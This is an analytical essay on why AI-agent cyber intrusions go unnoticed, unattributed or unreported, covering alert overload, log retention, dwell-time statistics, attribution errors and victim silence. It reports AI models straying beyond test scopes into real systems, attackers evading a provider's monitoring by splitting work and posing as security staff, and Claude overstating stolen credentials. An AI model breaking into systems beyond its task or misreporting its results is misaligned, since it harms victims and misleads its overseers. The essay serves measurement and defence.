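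Less directly, staff change the rules so that the alert never appears. If a backup program keeps setting off a rule, the obvious solution is to add an exception for that program. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) traced such exceptions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions are still in force after three years. Each one was probably sensible when added, but nobody has the job of checking whether it is still needed. The study covers only the shared collection, and companies that use the rules also make their own changes, which may be better or worse maintained.

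### Missing logs and missing staff

Some activity never triggers an alert because nothing records it. Mandiant describes intruders who settle in network devices, such as those at the edge of a company's network, or in hypervisors, the software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. Standard monitoring software often cannot run on either. Some intruders also delete logs.

Other records expire before anyone notices the intrusion. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that gives lasting access to a system, Mandiant found that the intruders went unnoticed for an average of 393 days, though one very long case can raise such an average considerably. In a case of average length, an organisation that keeps logs for the standard 90 days would have lost the first 303 days of logs by the time anyone noticed, including the record of how the intruder got in.

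Short log retention matters even for an intrusion that lasted an hour, because the first clue may come much later and from outside the company. By the time Anthropic sent notices about its April incidents, a company that kept logs for 90 days would have deleted the relevant entries or been about to. When Anthropic found the January 2026 intrusion, that company would have had no relevant logs left to check. Searching its old logs for signs of AI agents after the news from Hugging Face would not have revealed the intrusion either.

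NCSA keeps its records of network connections for only two years because they are several orders of magnitude larger than its alert logs, which makes them expensive to store. To limit the number of alerts, its software merges repeated scans into one alert that omits the list of machines scanned. As a result, Yang and colleagues could identify the target from the alert alone in only about half of cases.

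Even complete logs are of little use if nobody is there to act on them. The team at NCSA operated around the clock, with fewer people outside working hours. Attacks began on every day of the week, slightly more often on Saturdays, but the team discovered the most on Mondays and the fewest on Sundays. Discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning.

Most small organisations cannot afford to have someone watching for intrusions at all times. That takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs even before allowing for holidays. A company with 30 employees will not hire four people to watch its alerts. It may pay an outside firm, or leave it to whoever looks after the computers. Larger organisations can also be short of money. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed someone from a public-sector security team that had no central system for combining alerts, so its analysts had to go through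 each tool's logs separately.

The studies of alert overload all took place in organisations with security teams whose managers had agreed to give researchers access. The studies did not cover victims without a security team, who must miss a larger share of intrusions than NCSA does.

### Simulated attacks

The surest way to find out what defenders miss is to attack them with permission, because the testers then know exactly what happened. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) used data from five simulated attacks, including one on the live systems of a business software company. They labelled each alert by whether the attack had caused it.

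At the company, monitoring software on 44 servers raised 15,060 alerts in under six days, and 1,866 of them, or 12%, came from the attack. The share was far higher than at NCSA, partly because that week was certain to include an attack and partly because the attack was noisy, ending with ransomware encrypting files.

Whether a victim has a realistic chance of noticing an attack can depend on which logs it collects. A simulation called DEDALE ran an eight-day attack on a model company with 55 virtual machines. The attack caused only two of about 130,000 network alerts. It was much easier to see in the logs of the Windows machines, where standard detection rules produced 1,819 alerts, 51 of them from the attack.

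Every one of these attacks set off at least some alerts, but this is not a detection rate of 100%. The researchers were testing ways to rank alerts, so they needed attacks that had produced alerts. They also had no team on duty whose responses they could count. The simulations show how well hidden the evidence can be, but they do not measure how often a working team would find it.

Uetz and colleagues also show that better software can help. They scored each method of ranking alerts by the probability that it places a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Sorting alerts by the severity label that comes with each rule scored 0.72 on average, and exactly 0.5 at the software company. A combination of five signals reached 0.92. One of the most useful signals was whether several different rules had matched on the same machine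 within a short time.

With the 1,000 false alerts and ten real ones from the earlier example, a score of 0.92 means that a real alert ranks, on average, below about 80 false ones. A team could read that many in a day. But the method ranks each alert partly by what happened afterwards. When the researchers used only earlier alerts, as a team must at the moment an alert arrives, the average score fell to 0.75. Software of this kind is much better at finding an attack in past alerts than at catching one in progress.

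### Are agents harder to notice than people?

Speed is the most obvious reason victims might fail to notice an AI intrusion. Unit 42, the incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a ransomware attack in which a person used AI agents to break into a company's network. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* estimates that people would have needed around two weeks for the same work. Lorica's *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (2026) reports that the agents took less than ten hours. An attack that short could easily start and finish overnight, before the morning shift arrives.

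Human attackers had already become much faster, so comparing a fast AI agent with a slow human exaggerates the difference. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* gives the average time from break-in to data theft as nine days in 2021 and two days in 2024, with less than an hour in one case in five. Criminal groups often split the work, with one group breaking in and another taking over. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the takeover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It thinks the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still resulted from ordinary human and system failures.

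An intrusion's speed also does more to delay discovery than to prevent it. A few hours can decide whether a victim stops an attack, but the incident count is the same whether the victim notices that day or three weeks later. A fast intrusion goes uncounted only if nobody goes back to the old alerts before the logs expire. That is more likely with a stray agent than with ransomware, because ransomware victims soon find out about even an attack that takes only ten hours.

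There is good reason to think that agents are easier to notice. They try many things, and even failed actions can leave log entries. Lorica points out that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face case led nowhere. An agent that tries many different techniques on one machine within an hour produces the variety of alerts that scored well in the simulations. The techniques are also mostly familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes those used against Hugging Face as mundane and recommends watching for machine accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human". Elastic, which sells security software, says that its existing rules watch for the types of behaviour seen in that attack. This is plausible, but a matching rule only produces another alert, and Hugging Face had alerts that did not reach anyone quickly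 enough.

Defenders also have AI. After its AI-assisted monitoring had caught the intrusion, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than the days it would normally have expected. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own hardware. A small medical practice or a local charity probably could not do that at short notice, as a business that runs an AI platform can.

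A proper comparison would have human testers and AI agents attack the same networks without warning the defenders, then count how many attacks of each kind the defenders noticed. The 2026 cases cannot replace this test because the agents chose different targets than a criminal would, and nobody ran a human attack alongside them.

Without that test, the best guess is that a well-staffed security team will notice an agent at least as often as a person, though sometimes too late to stop it. The overall share of intrusions that victims notice could still fall, because attempts by agents take so few resources. A criminal with limited time has to choose targets, but Anthropic's research model went through thousands until it found a company that had left credentials on an open page. A company that does that may not watch its logs closely either.

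An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose organisations with a security team notice 60% of intrusions by people and 70% of intrusions by agents, while those without one notice 10% of either. If people's intrusions are split evenly between the two groups, victims notice 35% of them. If 80% of agents' intrusions are at organisations without a team, victims notice 22% of agents' intrusions, even though neither group is worse at noticing agents than people.

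## What do dwell-time statistics measure, and what do they leave out?

That example needed invented rates because nobody has measured how often victims notice intrusions. The closest published statistics come from security firms that investigate break-ins. For each case, the firm works out how long the intruder had been inside and who discovered the break-in. Nearly all the attackers in these statistics are people, and the statistics include only intrusions that somebody found.

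### Mandiant's figures for 2025

Mandiant's figures for 2025 come from more than 500,000 hours of its own investigations and cover only targeted attacks. The median dwell time, or how long an intrusion had lasted when someone discovered it, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024.

The median dwell time was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false pretences. Their employers give them accounts, so their sign-ins look normal.

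Dwell times vary widely. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025), which covers 2024, 45% of intrusions were discovered within a week, but 13% had lasted more than six months. The table shows who revealed the 2025 intrusions, with the 2024 medians for comparison.

| Who revealed the intrusion | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The victim | 52% | 41% | 10 days |
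| An outside party, such as the police or a security firm | 34% | 15% | 26 days |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% | 5 days |

Attackers who want a ransom tend to announce themselves quickly to get paid sooner. For 2025, CSO Online's *Faster attacks and 'recovery denial' ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) gives median dwell times of nine days for intrusions that victims found themselves and 25 days for those they learned of through external notification. The article does not explain whether the 25-day figure includes intrusions revealed by ransom notes. It probably doesn't, since the 2024 median was 26 days for notifications from outside parties alone and 11 days when Mandiant included the attackers' own announcements.

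Some recorded dwell times are probably too short, because when the earliest evidence is gone, investigators can only date an intrusion from the earliest surviving trace. For 34% of the 2024 intrusions, Mandiant could not establish how the intruder got in, and it takes this as a sign of poor logging and detection.

### Why the median changes

Over the longer term, Mandiant's median has fallen dramatically:

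| Year | Median dwell time (days) | Share that victims found themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 416 | 6% |
| 2014 | 205 | 31% |
| 2017 | 101 | 62% |
| 2020 | 24 | 59% |
| 2022 | 16 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% |

When victims found an intrusion themselves, the median dwell time fell from 57.5 days in 2017 to 13 in 2022. But the share of intrusions that victims found themselves also fell over the same period, from 62% to 37%, so a shorter dwell time does not mean that victims catch a larger share of intruders.

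The mix of attacks also affects the median. The median fell from 16 days to 10 in 2023, probably because ransomware had grown from 18% of cases to 23%, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. In 2025 ransomware fell to 13% of cases, from 21% the year before, and the median rose again. The mix cannot explain all of the changes in the median, since 2025 had less ransomware than 2022 but a slightly shorter median.

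Mandiant has offered two explanations for the latest rise in median dwell time. Its report cites the number of espionage and North Korean IT worker cases. Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting arm, suggests in the summary *M-Trends 2026* that attackers have become better at evading defences. The first explanation would be enough by itself, because more cases that take longer to detect would raise the median even if no attacker had improved.

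The share of intrusions that victims found themselves rose from 43% to 52%, which Kutscher also takes as evidence that organisations can see more of what happens on their own systems. That may be true, but the share would also rise if outsiders reported less. In 2024, out of every 100 known intrusions, victims found 43, outsiders reported 43 and attackers announced 14. If outsiders had reported a third fewer, and victims and attackers the same number, the victims' share would have been 50%.

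Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports a much lower median dwell time of three days, across 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Most of the organisations (56%) had 250 employees or fewer. More importantly, 69% of the cases came from customers whose systems Sophos was already monitoring. The median was two days for those cases and five for organisations that called Sophos in to respond to an incident.

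The previous year's Sophos median dwell time had fallen from four days to two, mainly because the company had added its monitored customers to the data, according to Channel Insider's *Sophos Releases 2025 Active Adversary Report, ID's Top Risks* (2025). Someone who saw only the median might have concluded that defenders had become twice as fast at detecting intrusions.

Neither firm's data are very useful for understanding AI agents. Sophos could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker in its whole caseload, a deepfake video that the target reported before it caused any harm. Mandiant's 2025 data end before the stray-agent intrusions that developers disclosed in 2026.

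### A median of 14 days with half the intrusions missing

Suppose 1,000 intrusions take place. Someone eventually finds 500 of them, with a median dwell time of 14 days, and nobody ever finds the other 500. The published median would be 14 days whether the number never found were 500, 50 or 50,000.

What a potential victim would want to know is how likely it is that an intruder will be caught within two weeks. Here the answer is 250 in 1,000, or 25%. A reader who takes the median to describe all intrusions would think it was 50%. In general,

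share of all intrusions found within the median time = 0.5 × share ever found

The median dwell time does not measure the share of intrusions that someone notices (d in the earlier formula).

Better detection can even make the statistic look worse. Suppose a new method uncovers 100 of the 500 hidden intrusions, all more than a year old, which raises the number of known cases from 500 to 600. The new median is roughly the 300th shortest dwell time, which used to be at the 60th percentile. If dwell times were distributed as in Mandiant's 2024 data, the median would rise from 11 days to nearly 30, although defenders had found a fifth more intrusions.

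Something like this may have happened in 2025. Mandiant says it responded to enough long-hidden intrusions that year to raise the global median dwell time. The figures would be the same whether there were more such intrusions or investigators found more of those that already existed.

### Growth makes dwell times look shorter

Dwell-time statistics omit intrusions that nobody has yet discovered when the data are collected, a problem called *right truncation*. When intrusions are becoming more common, this omission makes the average dwell time among new discoveries shorter than the true average.

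To see why, start with the intrusions that people discover today. One with a dwell time of t days began t days ago. If the number of new intrusions grows at a steady rate g, fewer began on that day than begin today, by a factor of exp(−gt). Let f(t) be the true distribution of dwell times, covering every intrusion that someone will eventually find. Among today's discoveries, a dwell time of t days then appears in proportion to

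f(t) × exp(−gt)

Long dwell times are under-represented because they come from a time when there were fewer intrusions.

The simplest case is an exponential distribution, in which a hidden intrusion has the same chance of discovery every day. If its true mean is m days, then f(t) = (1/m) × exp(−t/m), and multiplying by exp(−gt) gives a curve proportional to exp(−(1/m + g)t). This is another exponential distribution, with a shorter mean:

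observed mean = m / (1 + g × m)

Suppose the true mean m is 120 days and intrusions double every 120 days. The growth rate g is then ln 2 / 120, or about 0.0058 a day, and g × m is 0.693. The observed mean is 120 / 1.693, or about 71 days. Averaging the dwell times of new discoveries would therefore give a figure 41% too low, even with perfect records of every case.

The error grows with the speed of growth. In each row below, the true mean is 120 days:

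| Intrusions double every | Observed mean dwell time |
| --- | --- |
| Never (no growth) | 120 days |
| Year | 98 days |
| 120 days | 71 days |
| 60 days | 50 days |
| 30 days | 32 days |

The gap between the observed and true means also grows with the true dwell time. If intrusions double every 120 days, a true mean of 14 days would appear as 13, but a true mean of ten years would appear as about 165 days. When intrusions grow at rate g, the observed mean can never exceed 1/g, which is 173 days in this example. It is hard to estimate the true mean from an observed mean close to this limit.

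In the example with a true mean of 120 days, 41% of the intrusions that have begun are still undiscovered at any given time, even though someone will eventually find every one. That figure doesn't include intrusions that nobody will ever find.

Real dwell times include too many long cases to fit an exponential distribution. With Mandiant's 2024 median of 11 days, an exponential distribution would have almost no cases lasting more than six months, but 13% of the real cases lasted that long. A mixture of quick and slow cases is more realistic. Suppose half of all new intrusions have a mean dwell time of ten days, the other half have a mean of 300 days, and the number of new intrusions of each kind doubles every 120 days. The slow kind would make up only 28% of new discoveries. From discoveries alone, an analyst would underestimate both how common slow intrusions are and how long they last.

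This matters more for AI-agent intrusions than for the older kinds in Mandiant's data, because AI-agent intrusions are new and may be growing fast, though nobody has measured how fast. Even without growth, their short history limits the dwell times anyone can observe. The earliest stray-agent intrusion that Anthropic has reported dates from January 2026, so a dwell time counted from then could not reach a year until 2027. If some intrusions from 2026 take two years to find, they will be missing from every average until at least 2028.

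### Without the attackers' announcements

In Mandiant's 2025 figures, victims found 52 of every 100 intrusions themselves, outsiders reported 34, and attackers announced the other 14. A stray AI agent does not send a ransom note, so the cases that attackers announced are a poor guide to how such an intrusion would come to light. Excluding them, outsiders reported about 40% of cases.

Ransomware cases have little effect on this result, though they may differ from the rest in other ways. They made up 13% of the 2025 investigations, according to CSO Online. Without them and every other case that an attacker announced, outsiders account for about 41% of the remainder. The year has a larger effect, as the same calculation for 2024 gives 50%.

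Dropping the cases that attackers announced assumes that, without the announcement, either victims and outsiders would have found them in the same proportions as the other cases, or nobody would have found them. If victims would eventually have found all 14 announced cases in every 100, the outsiders' share would be 34%. If outsiders would have found all 14, it would be 48%. If nobody would have found them, up to 14 of every 100 known intrusions are known only because the attacker announced them.

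The adjusted figure of 40% fits an agent with no extortion motive better than the original does. But it still comes from cases in which people chose the targets, and the outsiders who report those cases are often police or security firms. When an agent strays, the outsider most likely to know is its developer. The share of intrusions that outsiders report could therefore be close to zero while no developer is searching its transcripts, then rise sharply when one does, as happened in July 2026.

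Like the median, the 34% figure comes only from known intrusions, so it does not measure how many were never found. It does mean that about a third of the victims in Mandiant's 2025 cases did not know they had an intruder until someone told them, or nearly half if ransom notes are included. These organisations also ended up with professional investigators.

### Organisations that never hired an investigator

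An organisation normally appears in data like these only if it learns of an intrusion and brings in an investigator. The data therefore omit organisations that never notice an intrusion and those that notice one but just change the passwords and carry on.

The cost of an investigation affects which victims appear in the data. Sophos saw a fourfold increase in cases of attempted business email compromise, in which criminals misuse a company's email for fraud. It suspects the increase came from a new service that let customers hire its investigators by the hour. This made smaller investigations affordable, so the number of cases could have risen without any change in the number of attacks.

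The missing organisations could bias the median dwell time in either direction. A team that cuts off an intruder within hours, as NCSA's did in November 2021, has little reason to call Mandiant, so the data omit some very short dwell times. They also omit organisations with nobody watching their systems, where intrusions may last for years. Every intrusion in the data was noticed, so adding the missing organisations could only lower the share of intrusions that anyone notices.

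Stray agents are especially likely to be missing from these datasets. Mandiant counts targeted attacks, and an agent that enters a company because the company's web address matches a made-up one may not qualify. The harm may also be too small to justify an investigation. A company that learned from Anthropic that a model had read a few hundred rows of its database might well fix the weak password without hiring an investigator.

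### Attacks that turned up years later

Researchers can use old records to find attacks that nobody noticed at the time. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012), who both worked at the antivirus company Symantec, used such records to look for *zero-day attacks*, which exploit a software flaw before it is publicly known. Since February 2008, customers who had agreed to share data had been sending Symantec a report of every program file they downloaded, whether or not it seemed harmful. The archive held 32 billion reports from 11 million computers.

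Symantec later updated its antivirus software to recognise many malicious files and the flaws they exploited. Bilge and Dumitras used the files' digital fingerprints to search the archive for the first time each one appeared on a customer's computer. If a file appeared before the flaw it exploited became public, they had found a zero-day attack.

Bilge and Dumitras found zero-day attacks on 18 flaws, 11 of which had no previous public record of such an attack. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, and 312 days on average. They concluded that there might be more than twice as many zero-day attacks as people had thought.

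The 312 days run from a malicious file's first appearance on any computer in the archive to the public disclosure of the flaw, so they can cover many victims and are not a dwell time in Mandiant's sense. A downloaded file shows only that an attack reached a computer, not that it succeeded.

The durations are lower bounds because the archive could not show anything from before February 2008. None of the ten attacks on flaws disclosed in 2008 and 2009 appears to have lasted as long as 11 months, but seven of the eight on flaws disclosed in 2010 and 2011 had lasted about 16 months or more. A simpler explanation than attackers becoming better at hiding, which may have happened, is that by then the archive went back far enough to show longer attacks.

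Even this search missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had already reported. Some attacks used files that changed from one victim to the next, so the fingerprints did not match. Others came through web pages or documents, which the archive did not cover, or hit so few organisations that they reached none of the 11 million computers.

A similar search could find traces of some AI-agent intrusions. For example, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and anyone with an archive of downloads could search it for the file's fingerprint. An agent that signs in with a guessed password may leave no file, so finding that intrusion later would require a record of the agent's actions, such as a developer's transcripts, or the victim's logs from the time, if the victim still had them.

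## Once noticed, how many intrusions are traced to AI and made public?

A detected intrusion becomes a public AI incident only if someone traces it to an AI agent and someone publishes it. Nobody has measured how often either happens. A few well-documented cases show what tracing requires, and studies of older kinds of cybercrime suggest how often victims keep quiet.

### Evidence that an agent was at work

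The AI provider usually has the best evidence, because when an attacker uses a commercial model, every instruction and reply passes through the provider's servers.

Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign mentioned earlier through such records. It detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent, according to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic describes as sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, a coding agent, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

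People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an attack, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several a second. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader.

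The victims could see almost none of this. The attackers relied mainly on standard open-source tools for security testing, which leave much the same traces no matter who runs them. Only Anthropic and the attackers could see the rate of requests to Claude.

A provider can miss malicious activity too. The attackers broke the work into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and they told Claude that they worked for security firms. This delayed detection of the campaign until the sustained activity exposed it. Anthropic also sees only the use of Claude, so it can't follow an attacker who switches to another company's model.

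Those records can also make an attack look more successful than it was. Claude sometimes reported obtaining credentials that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. A count based on these reports would have included intrusions that never happened.

Outsiders could check little of Anthropic's account. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic published no *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can search for in their own logs. Independent researchers disputed the account for that reason. Anthropic did not name the targets either. The lack of evidence is a good reason to be cautious about details such as the 80 to 90% estimate, but a weaker reason to doubt that the campaign happened, since Anthropic was admitting that its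 product had helped break into government agencies. However, the account also served as advertising for Claude's abilities.

An attacker's own files can be nearly as informative as an AI provider's. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, was looking for traces of active hackers online when it found extensive conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. Check Point Research says that a single operator compromised nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The recovered records contain 1,088 prompts from the operator and 5,317 commands the AI carried out, or about five commands per prompt. A person was clearly involved throughout, but Claude did enough of the work for these to count as AI-agent intrusions.

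A second security firm, Dragos, examined part of the evidence. Its *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files from the attack on the water utility that serves Monterrey, most of them AI-written malicious scripts. Dragos found a serious compromise of the utility's office network and concluded that Claude had done most of the technical work. An attempt to get from there into the industrial systems failed. Dragos worked from material that Gambit had recovered, so its analysis is a second opinion on the same evidence.

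The AI companies also provided some confirmation. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved, and OpenAI banned the accounts the attacker had used for ChatGPT. OpenAI and Dragos differ, however, on what OpenAI's models did. OpenAI said its tools had refused the attempts to misuse them, whereas Dragos describes GPT models processing the collected data and turning it into structured Spanish text. It can therefore be hard to tell which model did what, even when the conversations survive.

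Recovered files can also show when AI played only a small part. The security firm TrendAI analysed three servers that attackers had left exposed after operations against Japan (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026). On the first server, a platform had divided the attack among 44 agents and tested for weaknesses at at least 19 organisations. On the second, a person had led the attack and used a language model to speed up planning and tool-making. On the third, AI had only helped write the tools. TrendAI could not tell which models the attackers had used.

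Only the first of these campaigns clearly involved agents, and an organisation tested for weaknesses was not necessarily breached. The three campaigns could easily have looked alike to their victims. A victim who found an AI-written script, for example, would not know whether an agent had run it or a person had asked a chatbot for it and run it by hand.

Gambit and TrendAI both relied on files that attackers had left where strangers could read them. More careful attackers don't do that, and they are probably also better at hiding from their victims. Cases documented this way are likely to make AI-assisted attackers look clumsier than they are.

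Sometimes the malicious software itself is direct evidence that AI was involved, if the victim keeps a copy. Mandiant has observed two malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that send questions to a language model while they run. It also investigated a case where a program called QUIETVAULT used an AI tool already installed on the victim's machine to look for login tokens. But a program that sends a model a few fixed questions is not an agent in the sense used here, and an agent working from the attacker's own computer may leave no such program behind.

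### What a victim can infer from behaviour

Most victims can judge whether an intruder was an AI only from its behaviour. Hugging Face identified an autonomous agent this way, with help from the agent's own logs, but could not tell whose it was. Many companies probably could not distinguish an AI agent from routine automated traffic in their logs, and Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, advises companies to ask whether they could.

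Speed is the most obvious clue that an intruder is an AI agent, but ordinary scripts are fast too. A better sign is that the intruder responds sensibly to each error within a second or two, for hours, since a script normally follows a fixed plan and a person needs time to read. Investigators can still mistake a skilled person with good tools for an agent, or miss an agent because it waits for human approval.

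The base-rate problem that Axelsson described for alarms also applies here. Suppose victims notice 1,000 intrusions, 50 of them carried out by AI agents, and that an agent-like pattern of behaviour appears in 80% of those 50 and 10% of the other 950. These numbers are invented, but a clue this reliable would be hard to find.

| | Intrusions | Show the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carried out by agents | 50 | 40 |
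| Carried out in other ways | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 |

Suppose two analysts review the same 1,000 intrusions. If the first attributed every intrusion with the pattern to AI, the count would be 135, nearly three times the true number. Only 30% of those attributions would be right, and the analyst would miss ten real AI intrusions. If the second required recovered prompts or a provider's records, and those existed for only five cases, the count would be five.

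The strict standard is better for a list of confirmed cases because its entries are reliable. It also makes the proportion of intrusions traced to AI depend heavily on who is willing to share records. Intrusions by stray agents are traced to AI more often than attacks that people direct, because the agents' developers hold the transcripts.

### Blaming AI without evidence

The most prominent case of overattribution is *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management. It stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors worked at MIT and two at Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity products.

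The figure comes from a list of 2,811 ransomware attacks, of which the paper attributes 2,272, or 80.83%, to groups that use AI. Its table of prominent groups shows how it reached that total:

| Group | Attacks |
| --- | --- |
| LockBit | 815 |
| RansomHub | 548 |
| Akira | 314 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 |
| BlackBasta | 155 |
| Cactus | 93 |
| DragonForce | 84 |
| Funksec | 74 |
| Total | 2,272 |

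These eight groups account for all 2,272 attacks. Once the researchers had classed a group as using AI, they counted all of its attacks, and there is no sign that they checked each one for AI use. If a group had used a chatbot to polish a single email, they would have counted every attack it carried out in two years.

The evidence about the groups was also thin. For Akira, the table cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025. This prediction doesn't show that AI drove the attacks of the previous two years. Elsewhere the paper gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks. Both date from 2017 and spread by copying themselves automatically, as computer worms had done for decades.

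Later in the year, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called the paper "almost complete nonsense" and said it gave no evidence for describing nearly every major group as using AI, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that specialists could not see how the researchers had established that AI was involved. MIT Sloan removed the paper from its website and said it was working on an update. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it.

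Siegel is right that it needs measuring, but the error was large. If someone had put these cases in an AI incident database, thousands of its entries would have been based on a group's reputation, and the wrong entries might have far outnumbered the incidents it was missing.

Mandiant came close to the opposite conclusion about the following year. It does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, although it saw attackers use AI to do reconnaissance, deceive people and develop malware. Its evidence is much better than the MIT paper's because it comes from investigations of actual break-ins.

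Mandiant attributes most successful intrusions to human and system failures, such as poor security practices, but an intrusion can involve both these failures and AI. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, got into a company's database because security was weak, and an investigator who looked only at the company's systems could reasonably have blamed the weak security. Mandiant's investigators work mainly with the traces an attack leaves at the victim, where evidence of an agent is hardest to find. Their judgement makes it unlikely that AI caused a large share of the 2025 intrusions they saw, but agents could still have done some of the work in a fair number of them.

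### Victims who know and keep quiet

Even a victim that knows exactly what happened may tell nobody. For about seven months, until January 2023, the FBI had secret access to the network of Hive, a ransomware group, and could identify its victims whether or not they came forward. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that only about 20% of them had reported the attack to law enforcement.

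About 20% of the victims reported the attack, so police relying on reports alone would have had to multiply their count by five to get the true number. Ransomware victims nearly always know they have been attacked, so failure to notice explains little of this gap. The 20% is therefore close to the share of victims who report an attack once they notice it, and it is reliable because the list of victims came from the attackers' side. A developer's transcripts could provide a similar list for stray AI agents.

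The 20% figure is not a sound estimate of the share of AI-agent intrusions that become public. Reports to the FBI are usually confidential. A ransomware attack can become public even if the victim never reports it, because ransomware groups often publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, but stray agents do not publish names.

Listed companies have a particular reason to stay silent, since bad news can lower their share price. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that US companies disclosed themselves with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. In the month when the attack came to light, share values fell by about 3.6% for the withheld attacks and 0.7% for the disclosed ones. The researchers concluded that managers tend to withhold the more serious attacks, and estimated that managers disclose an attack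 once investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened.

Investors may have been partly punishing the secrecy itself, in which case the withheld attacks were less severe than the larger fall in share prices suggests. The study also could not include attacks that stayed secret. For stray agents, the bias may be the opposite. An agent that reads a few hundred rows of a database and leaves probably won't move a share price, so the company has little reason to hide the intrusion or to announce it.

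### Asking victims directly

Surveys can reach victims who never reported anything. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks a random sample of households about crimes they have experienced, has found that fewer than one in seven frauds reach the police or the national fraud reporting centre. Most of these victims are individuals, and many lost small sums, so companies might report more often. But the FBI found a roughly similar figure for Hive using a different method.

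The UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey questions organisations instead, by telephone and online. In the 2025 edition, which had a random sample of 2,180 businesses, 43% said they had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Most of these were phishing, and receiving a fraudulent email is enough to count, so the figure is far too high to be a rate of intrusions. The survey report warns that it can cover only what organisations have identified, so it misses any intrusion a company never noticed, even when the company answers honestly.

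Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, showed that surveys can also greatly overestimate losses. If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people. One person who falsely claims to have lost $50,000 then adds $10 billion to the estimated national loss. Nobody can report a negative loss, so no opposite error can cancel it.

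One wrong answer distorts a survey that counts intrusions less than one that adds up losses, because each company can add only one "yes" to the count. But when intrusions are rare, false reports can still outnumber true ones. If ten of 2,000 surveyed companies have had an AI-agent intrusion and know it, and 2% of the other 1,990 wrongly believe they have had one, the survey will get about 50 positive answers, five times the true number. If only two of the ten victims had noticed, it would get about 42 positive answers, about 40 of them wrong. The survey would then overstate the number of intrusions while missing eight of the ten real ones.

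A survey estimate that is too high also makes the reporting rate too low if the rate is calculated by dividing police reports by that estimate. The Hive figure avoids this problem, so it is more convincing evidence that most victims do not report, though it describes only one criminal group.

### A testing firm that would not say

Irregular ran the tests in which Anthropic's models strayed onto the real internet. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. OpenAI's model compromised a website that shared its name with the target in the exercise, much as Claude Opus 4.7 had. Both incidents became public in August 2026, Meta's about a week after Anthropic's disclosure.

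Martin asked Irregular whether any other clients had had the same problem. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the company could not "go into further details". The spokesperson also said that there were "no current open issues", but would not say whether this referred to faulty test environments or to undisclosed incidents.

This is not good evidence that there were more. A testing firm may owe its clients confidentiality, and a company facing possible legal claims has reason to say little whatever the truth is. But one supplier's mistake affected three of the best-known AI developers, and Irregular may be the only organisation that can say how many of its clients had the same fault. If one of them was a small developer few journalists would recognise, the case could easily stay private.

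### When the victim denies it

In Mexico, some of the alleged victims disputed that they had been breached. The national electoral institute told reporters that it had not identified any breach or unauthorised access in recent months. The state government of Jalisco denied a breach and said that only federal networks were affected. The federal tax authority, which Gambit also named as a victim, did not immediately comment, according to Claims Journal.

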